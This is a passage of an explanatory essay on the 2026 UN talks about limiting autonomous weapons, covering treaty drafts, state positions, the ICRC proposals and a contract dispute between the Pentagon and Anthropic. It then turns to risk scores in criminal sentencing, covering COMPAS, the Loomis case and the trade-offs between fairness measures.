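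Bangladesh worried that "directly or indirectly" would let the human role become remote or procedural. That danger is real, but the ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than Israel, agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because air defence systems may face threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

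"Context-appropriate" had allowed the amount of control to vary, with more over a city than over empty sea. States could also have used the word to justify very little control, because the December text didn't specify how much each context required. During the final week, the Chair's draft moved context into a separate paragraph on the factors that bear on human judgement. Canada wanted to keep the idea because people need to know the context to decide what control an attack requires. Dropping the adjective changes little if a commander still has to consider the context when making that decision.

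The removal of concrete measures matters more than the change in wording. The rule on making and transferring unlawful weapons was removed on 3 September. According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" could weaken existing obligations. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. The elements therefore focus on the use of autonomous weapons and no longer cover the sale of one that nobody could use lawfully.

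The ban on a system changing its own mission seems to have been removed even later. On the afternoon of 4 September, Türkiye still read paragraph 36(d) as a rule about mission parameters, and stated for the record that it would allow autonomous navigation and self-protection within settings a person had authorised. But the following week, France listed limits on a system modifying its mission parameters among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks. France also listed reviews of modified systems, the technical characteristics of tests, and accountability in practice. Panama added ethics and operational guidance on applying human judgement and control.

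Without the rule on modified weapons, a weapon could be used with changes that its legal review did not cover. For example, a drone can pass its review with software that recognises tanks and receive an update a month later that adds trucks. States that have joined Additional Protocol I may well have to review the drone again under that treaty, but the elements no longer say so explicitly. The United States said afterwards that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

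The December text required testing but did not require the weapon to be predictable. By July the draft had gained a clause on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Australia wanted to add "adequately", since no system is perfectly predictable. According to a United Nations transcript of that debate, Britain objected that none of the words had a distinct legal meaning. It also said that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how software reached an output, not to finding the person responsible. Describing the adopted report, in den Bosch mentioned only a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

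He had introduced "can be understood" on 3 September because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that someone understands a weapon. That is difficult, but a manufacturer could satisfy the new wording with a good manual, even if the officer on duty had never opened it. The earlier wording rightly placed the duty on the state that sends the officer out with the weapon.

Türkiye also said it read every "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that already bind the state concerned. On that reading, the adopted rules on use add almost nothing to the law for a state that already takes IHL seriously. Austria said the outcome was well below its expectations but still wanted negotiations to begin from it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations despite what had been lost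 from it.

### The ICRC's two-part proposal

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or anti-personnel, and restrict all others. The first ban is close to the prohibition that survived, which covers effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. Neither the December text nor the adopted report has an equivalent of the second.

In August 2026 it proposed a paragraph prohibiting the development and use of weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person in some other way. Without this second part, a developer could train software to look for helmets or rifles and claim that the weapon was attacking objects.

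For weapons that remained legal, the ICRC wanted to restore a limit on targets from earlier drafts. The limit would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. For example, an army may carry soldiers in a civilian bus in the morning and return it to the bus company by noon. A weapon launched while the army was using the bus could still identify it as a target after its return. A tank is much less likely to stop being a military objective.

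This restriction would settle some of the cases that paragraph 25 leaves open. The tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia held propane and were not military by nature, so if the drone counted as autonomous, the restriction would have forbidden its mission regardless of who chose the station. It would still allow a ship's gun to shoot down missiles. Officials could also check compliance before launch by examining which objects the software accepts as targets, whereas they can assess "control and human judgment" only by learning what a commander knew and did.

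The proposal is harder to apply to a weapon like the Hornet. Armoured vehicles and trucks built for an army are military by nature, but a requisitioned civilian lorry full of ammunition is a military objective only because of its use. From above, it may look the same on camera as a lorry delivering food. The Hornet's crews would have to limit the software to vehicles with distinctive military shapes, so they could not use it against many lawful targets. The ICRC accepts this military disadvantage in exchange for fewer strikes on civilian vehicles.

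The distinction between people and objects also leaves a gap for machine guns and mortars, which are military objects by nature but usually have soldiers beside them. A weapon that searched for mortars would satisfy the proposed limit on targets, and the ban would not clearly stop it, because its target profile represents the mortar and not the crew. If the crew were trying to surrender when the weapon arrived, they would face the same danger as from one that searched for people. Limits on time and area would reduce that danger, but removing it would require a specific rule. The ICRC is still raising the issue, and ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, called for states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

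## Why states disagree about binding limits on autonomous weapons

The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel systems would need the consent of states that do not want any treaty. On 21 November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. It did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding. Most governments there had wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

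### Thirteen years of talks

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for them. Many countries hoped for a ban at the review conference of December 2021. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the ban's opponents.

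In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Governments that rejected a treaty could still take part, because this wording did not commit them to one.

States that wanted to move faster also used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution but cannot bind states. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in its disarmament committee to urge the CCW to start negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against and nine states abstained, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Russia has opposed these resolutions since the first one in 2023, and told the CCW in 2025 that moving the subject to other forums would be counterproductive. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but has since changed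 sides. It also supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and then opposed it in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The expert group's last session, in September 2026, nearly failed. According to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026), a senior diplomat said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. Two diplomats said Washington had formally asked at least six countries to back it. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text in private on the final day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", the reference to ethics, and a requirement that people review targets identified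 by AI before an attack. Each delegation had brought about ten lawyers. The changes came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Austria publicly complained, without naming countries, that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States.

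### The last night in November

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within a year. The treaty would have been a protocol to the CCW, binding only the states that joined it. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the responsible committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report.

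Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and delegates spent the rest of the week arguing over individual words. Løvold (2026) traces the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the treaty became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could fully explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on screen still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

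Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Her more hopeful reading has some basis. The previous mandate called only for elements, whereas this one calls for an instrument, and the group can still recommend that states adopt it as a binding protocol. But that recommendation will also need consensus, so the states that refused the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block it in 2028.

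### Whether existing law is enough

At the preparatory talks in September, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions and that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States also holds that IHL already provides the framework, and prefers something closer to guidelines than a treaty. Le Poidevin counted India and Türkiye among the supporters of that position. Türkiye told the expert group that its work should not serve even as a step towards a binding instrument.

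States that oppose a new treaty on autonomous weapons have a reasonable case. Guided missiles and remotely piloted drones came into use without treaties of their own, and the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to them. A detailed treaty might soon become outdated, or encourage a government to argue that anything the treaty omits is allowed.

Austria replies that without common rules there will be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The ICRC and Human Rights Watch add that the existing rules assume a person will judge the circumstances of an attack, and that states need to specify what that person must know and do. Suppose two armies send the same drone to hunt trucks along the same road. One requires scouts to check the road within ten minutes of launch, while the other accepts a report from that morning. Both can say in good faith that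 they took all feasible precautions, and no court is likely to rule otherwise. The first army's practice is much safer for civilians on the road, and a treaty could make it the minimum.

Existing law also differs from state to state. Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed rules on proportionality and precautions, but the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it. Much of its content still binds them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as legally binding. But a United Nations transcript shows that when Türkiye accepted the September text, it put on record that it was not acknowledging that the text reflected customary law. States can't easily rely on existing law while leaving open how much of it applies to them.

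The United States partly agrees with Austria. In September it listed "how existing IHL rules apply" among the topics that needed more work, and suggested subgroups of legal and technical experts to address them. Both governments therefore want to elaborate the law, but they disagree about whether the result should be binding, and so about whether one government could hold another to it. Austria has the stronger argument, because an opponent cannot base its plans on an interpretation it has never seen.

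In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even though armies had not yet used them widely and a general rule against unnecessary suffering already existed. The ban is a precedent for a preventive rule, but few armies thought they needed blinding lasers.

### China, India and Ukraine

China has the most unusual position of the major powers. It supports banning some autonomous weapons, but defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover nothing. Its 2022 working paper, one of the proposals that UNIDIR (2023) compared, describes "unacceptable" weapons by five characteristics:

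- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in their operation;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations.

China has proposed banning autonomous weapons defined by five characteristics, including that they cannot be switched off and that they kill indiscriminately. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a manufacturer can escape the ban by fitting an off-switch. Weapons that kill indiscriminately are already unlawful. In September 2026, China said that it supports the continuous development of rules within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say that the rules should be binding.

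India wants the discussions to continue long enough to keep up with the technology, and warns against stigmatising it. It also argues that states face "different security realities", implying that a country with hostile neighbours will give up less.

Ukraine's situation is the most pressing. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Weapons that work without a crew or a radio link obviously appeal to Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. But Ukraine also has a strong interest in limits, because Russia sends drones of the kind that exploded in Zaporizhzhia into its cities.

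### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons may eventually comply with the law of war better than people do. In his view, a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It does not act out of panic or revenge, and it can record everything its sensors detect. Arkin drew partly on a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half said that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging their property without need. Russia now makes a similar argument, and told the September talks that these weapons could significantly reduce harm.

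The survey shows that soldiers can behave badly, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't measure how often a machine would mistake a civilian for a combatant. Infantry may also be the wrong comparison, because the alternative to autonomy for most of the weapons under discussion is a remote drone pilot. Someone steering a drone from a cellar 20 kilometres away is in less danger than an infantryman on patrol and can usually wait before firing.

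A fair test would show people and software the same scenes, whose correct answers the testers know, and count the civilians each would have attacked and the lawful targets each would have missed. To be 95% confident that a weapon wrongly attacks civilians in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a single mistake (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). Real encounters are not independent, because every copy of the software has the same faults and the enemy will look for them. A result from open desert may not hold months later in a town where the enemy has started moving ammunition in bread vans.

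None of this refutes Arkin, who has supported a moratorium until such weapons can meet the required standard. His argument is a good reason to demand proof of reliability, and it is hard to reconcile with the deletion of "reliable" from the September text. Russia reportedly helped get the word deleted a week before it praised the weapons' advantages.

### Would only the careful obey?

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described military AI as a "prisoner's dilemma", BTW Media reported from a summit in Spain where neither the United States nor China would back a non-binding statement. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. On this view, a treaty would disarm the states that comply and give the others an advantage.

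The risk of obeying a limit that an enemy ignores depends on the rule. A total ban on autonomous weapons could put the army that obeys it at a serious disadvantage. Requiring a weapon to stay within a set area, or to recognise only military vehicles, would be less of a disadvantage and has some benefits for that army, because its own trucks and soldiers are also on the battlefield. States have also partly solved this problem in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Under Article 7, a protocol governs relations between the states that have joined it, so a member fighting a non-member does not owe it the same restraint unless the non-member agrees to apply the rules. If Poland joined a protocol on autonomous weapons and Russia did not, the protocol would not have to restrict Poland in a war with Russia. But it would then offer civilians the least protection in the wars that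 people worry about most.

Cheating by a state that has joined a treaty is harder to deal with. A former official of the nuclear test ban organisation, quoted in Global Issues' *AI’s ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025), pointed out that AI-guided weapons lack the forensic signatures of nuclear arms. Two drones may be identical except for their software, which a technician can change in minutes. Inspectors would need to see the code, but Türkiye has said that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data.

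Investigators can still learn something after a strike, as they did in Zaporizhzhia, though that depended on wreckage surviving and on the victims' side having the skill to analyze it. Limits on use are easier to check this way than a ban on capability, because investigators can see a pattern of strikes far from any military vehicle without knowing what the software could do. A treaty could also require weapons to keep tamper-proof logs, but the army that owns the logs would have to hand them over.

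The lack of reliable inspection is a serious objection to a treaty that works only if everyone complies. It is a weaker objection to rules on how armies fight, since most of international humanitarian law has no inspectors either.

### Jamming, speed and numbers

Jamming is the most common practical argument against requiring a link to a human operator. If an operator has to approve the strike, the enemy can disable the weapon by cutting the signal. Both armies in Ukraine have partly solved this with drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, so it suits short attacks better than flights of hundreds of kilometres. A drone that stays locked on a truck its operator has already chosen can also keep working after it loses the signal. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for letting software finish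 an attack, but a weaker one for letting it choose the target.

Speed matters most in air defence, the case Singapore raised in the talks. But hardly anyone proposes that a ship's crew approve each shot at incoming missiles, and even the ICRC's restrictions would not require it.

The better argument for autonomy is that an army may not have enough operators to control many drones at once. If it launches 500 together and each needs an operator for the last ten minutes of flight, it needs 500 operators or has to let some of the drones select their own targets. Launches spread over time need far fewer people. Ukraine's 10,000 Hornets in three months come to about 110 a day, and ten minutes on each would take only about 18 hours of work a day, which a handful of crews could manage. An army short of people will have this problem with large attacks even if its radio links are perfect. A treaty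 that requires human approval for every strike would limit the size of those attacks, which is a defect or a benefit depending on who is attacking.

### Limits written into a contract

The American argument that existing law is enough also came up in a 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January the department adopted an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, allows no limits on the use of AI beyond a standard of "any lawful use". It then demanded that Anthropic accept that standard.

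Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He thought autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. The department answered that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work.

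Anthropic sued in two courts in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views and misusing powers meant to protect against sabotage. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. Neither court decided whether a contract may limit how the military uses a weapon, or whether the weapons are safe.

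The department could also go to another supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement's restriction on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each strike, so the restriction adds little to it. Both sides had a point. Private companies are poorly suited to settling the rules of war, but Anthropic was trying to set limits where neither Congress nor the CCW had done so.

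### Leaving the CCW

States that want a treaty can call a conference to negotiate one without Russia's agreement. Under Article 8 of the Convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and a conference follows if a majority agrees, which means 65 of the 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). By September, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, so supporters appear to have enough votes. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could attend and claim a veto again.

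Negotiators have twice avoided such a veto by working outside the CCW. After the CCW produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. When the CCW failed to agree on talks about cluster munitions in 2006, Norway did the same, and states adopted that ban in Dublin in May 2008. In both cases a core group of governments set a deadline, worked closely with campaigners and the ICRC, and did not let any single state block the text. States can also turn to the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it.

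The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either ban, but the landmine treaty seems to have influenced some of them. American forces used anti-personnel mines only once, on a tiny scale, in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Several European countries near Russia have since withdrawn from the treaty because they think they may need mines to stop an invasion, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint in March 2026.

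Autonomous weapons are harder to limit by treaty than anti-personnel mines were. By the 1990s many officers thought mines had little military value compared with the harm they did, maiming thousands of civilians each year. Armies expect autonomous drones to become more useful, and campaigners can so far point to few confirmed victims. Countries can also identify, count and destroy mines, whereas the ability to choose a target may be a software setting on a drone that remains legal.

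South Africa and South Korea both want the work to continue, and in September they warned against splitting it between forums. A treaty without the main military powers might leave two sets of rules, and those powers would feel free to ignore the stricter one. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the outcome as uncertain whether governments stay in the CCW, find a new forum or fall back on voluntary pledges.

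A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could restore the rule that the CCW dropped from its September text, which barred making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. A group that included Germany, France, Italy and Brazil could apply that rule to its own manufacturers and exporters without Russian or American agreement. The rule would not have stopped the drone in Zaporizhzhia, but it could make similar weapons harder to build or buy for armies and armed groups that depend on imported parts.

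## Criminal sentencing and the rule that a judge decides

Almost everywhere, a judge must pass sentence in criminal cases, the kind of rule that states could not agree on for weapons. Hardly anyone proposes letting software set prison terms. The dispute is over how far a risk score may influence the judge's decision, and whether requiring a human judge protects defendants as much as it is supposed to.

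### How a COMPAS score comes about

Developers build sentencing tools much as they built the Public Safety Assessment, by searching old records for facts associated with later crimes. Most tools give each fact a number of points, and a new defendant's score is the total. By 2019, 28 American states used such tools at sentencing, and at least seven more had counties that did (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*).

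The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff supervise and treat offenders. It uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the leading American case on these tools, describes the report the judge sees. Three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, show the risk of misconduct before trial, any new offence and a new violent offence. The report also lists questions and answers, such as how many times police have arrested the person, but Northpointe keeps secret how COMPAS weighs them.

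COMPAS scores are ranks within a comparison group. On the scale for missing court, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) treats one to four as low, five to seven as medium, and eight to ten as high. An eight means that roughly 70% of the comparison group scored lower, not that the defendant has an 80% chance of the predicted behavior. The same person could score eight in one state and six in another that uses a different comparison group.

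New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services checked COMPAS scores against later arrests. Police rearrested 16.9% of the people with low scores, 32.7% of those with medium scores and 53.8% of those with high scores. If someone picked one person who was rearrested and one who wasn't, the rearrested person would have the higher score about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores are useful for estimating rearrest rates in a large group, but they are weak evidence about one defendant, since nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest.

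### What Loomis allowed and forbade

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. All three of his COMPAS risk scores were high. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and his risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

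Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because he could not check its secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both.

The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may use it to pick out low-risk offenders for an alternative to prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also name other factors that support the sentence independently. Any report containing a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

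- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies raise the question of whether COMPAS puts too many minority offenders in the high-risk group;
- nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

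These limits are hard to apply. If a low score moves a prison-bound offender onto probation, the score has helped decide who goes to prison, because offenders with high scores are not diverted. The judge who sentenced Loomis had cited his score when ruling out probation. The court let the sentence stand largely because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Nobody can check a statement like that, and a judge who had relied heavily on the score could make it in good faith. Courts could make such statements checkable by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score, but *Loomis* does not require this.

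Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked, and that few answers were available. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin. Indiana's highest court had earlier ruled similarly, allowing scores to influence how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length. By contrast, a Kentucky statute requires sentencing judges to consider the results of a risk assessment.

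### Rules for courts elsewhere

Recital 61 of the EU AI Act says that AI can support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but creates no duty itself. A 2026 delay moved the start of the Act's binding duties on high-risk systems, including those for courts, to December 2027.

China's Supreme People's Court said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, and the judge stays responsible for the judgment. Users may decline the software's help or stop using it at any time. But in the same opinion, the court encourages software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. A judge who knows that court managers may see these warnings has a reason to stay close to the average, even though the software's output is officially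 for reference only.

Colombia's rule came from a 2023 case in which a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for his therapy, and included the answers in a ruling for the child. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified the decision before using ChatGPT. The court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning about facts, evidence and law, and that judges must disclose their use of AI and check its output. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which the council did that December.

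UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, published non-binding guidelines for courts in December 2025. They advise judges worldwide to use AI as an aid and to make the decisions themselves.

Of these texts, only the Colombian judgment explains much about what makes a decision the judge's own. On its account, the judge reasons first and uses the machine afterwards. Most risk scores reverse that order because they reach the judge in a report before the hearing.

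### Why a score is not a sentence

Lawyers usually begin with the defendant's right to an individual sentence. A risk score describes people who resemble the defendant on paper, so it can be wrong about the defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a poor record of complying with supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

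A judge who looks at the same young man and expects trouble is also generalising from earlier defendants, only less systematically. But the judge can consider facts that the tool leaves out. For example, a burglar who has lost the use of his legs since his last arrest still has the same record and score. The department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases for such reasons. The right to an individual sentence therefore requires someone who looks for these facts and can act on them, but it does not show that the judge should ignore the score in the other 90% of cases.

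Defendants must also be able to contest the evidence against them. Loomis could check the answers on his form, including the entry for 12 earlier arrests. But if the true number had been nine, he could not have worked out whether correcting it would change his score. The court thought it was enough that he could dispute the inputs and argue that the result was wrong. This gave him only a weak way to contest the score, because he could not see how Northpointe had calculated it.

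Publishing the formula would solve most of this problem without removing the tool. Virginia, for example, uses a worksheet that a defence lawyer can add up by hand. Secret tools also do not seem to be much more accurate. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools with two inputs predicted as well as COMPAS, which can use 136. The right to contest a score is therefore a good argument only against secret tools, because a judge's private hunch is harder to contest than any worksheet.

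Judges are supposed to deal with that by giving reasons. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasoning behind it. But the written reasons may not be the real ones. In an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, 31 federal judges decided a war crimes appeal, and they were more likely to uphold the conviction if the defendant was unsympathetic. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, and no judge mentioned it in writing. Language models can also produce fluent reasons, so the duty to give reasons cannot by itself explain why a judge must be human. The duty is a stronger argument for human judges when combined with the idea that a judge should be someone who could also be put on trial.

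The strongest objection comes from the distinction between predicting what offenders will do and judging what they deserve, which also limited Huq's case for machine decisions. Wisconsin Supreme Court precedent recognises deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public as purposes of a sentence, but a reoffending score doesn't measure how much retribution an offender deserves. The conflict is clearest with young offenders. Their age raises their scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but many people think it also makes them less to blame and so deserving of a lighter sentence.

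Norval Morris, a criminal law scholar, proposed that the punishment an offender deserves should set the maximum sentence, and that the court may consider risk when choosing a sentence within that limit. *Assessing risk*, an article on sentencing in the journal *Judicature*, calls this the most influential compromise of its kind. If a burglary deserves at most three years, a high risk score might justify three years instead of one, but never five. As written, *Loomis* is stricter, since it bars courts from letting the score affect the severity of a sentence at all. For sex offenders, Virginia lets risk increase sentences far more than either approach allows. A high enough score raises the upper end of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, which is hard to defend unless the original range was far below what the crime deserved.

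The argument from desert does not prove that only a person can set a sentence. Virginia's guidelines already use worksheets to produce a recommended range, and judges stay within it in about 80% of cases. Commissioners made the moral choices when they wrote the worksheets. Judges contribute by noticing when those choices do not fit the person in court, and they need the power to depart from them.

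### Two groups of a thousand

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk COMPAS score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both cannot also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

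Suppose a tool sorts people by risk of reoffending in two groups of 1,000 each. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 30% will. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags as high-risk reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
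| People it flags who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

A person in group A who will never offend again is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as a similar person in group B. No one has set a harsher standard for group A. The difference follows from an equation in Chouldechova's paper:

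share wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × share of reoffenders found

Here p is the group's reoffending rate and v is the share of flags that are correct. With v and the last term both fixed at 60%, the result depends only on p. The result is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40 for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.17 for group B.

The difference matters when sentences depend on the label. If people labeled high-risk get three years and everyone else gets one, non-reoffenders serve an average of 1.8 years in group A and about 1.34 in group B. Those in group A serve about five and a half months longer on average because of the group they resemble.

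Officials could make the error rates equal only by giving up something else. If the tool wrongly flagged 40% of group B's non-reoffenders, as it does for group A, that would be 280 people. It would then flag 460 people in group B, of whom about 39% would reoffend. A judge would have to remember that "high risk" meant a 60% chance of reoffending for group A and a 39% chance for group B. Raising the threshold for group A instead would make the tool miss more of that group's reoffenders.

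Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not reoffend should also be the same in each group. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates, so a slightly better tool will not remove the conflict.

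Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies just as much to a system of human decision-makers, so a human judge is subject to it too. Replacing "the tool flags" in the table with "the judge imprisons because of expected reoffending" would leave every number the same. Judges seem exempt only because they do not write down their predictions, so nobody can draw up the table for them.

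They can avoid this problem, though only partly, if they stop punishing people for what they may do. If two burglars with the same record get the same sentence for the same burglary, the sentence doesn't depend on a prediction that could be wrong. This is the argument from desert again, and it supports the *Loomis* ban on using scores for severity more strongly than anything in *Loomis* itself. But a criminal record partly reflects where police patrol. Reoffending rates do too, because researchers can count only the offences that come to official notice. In the Broward data, which covered 6,150 defendants, those rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

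### What judges in Virginia did with scores

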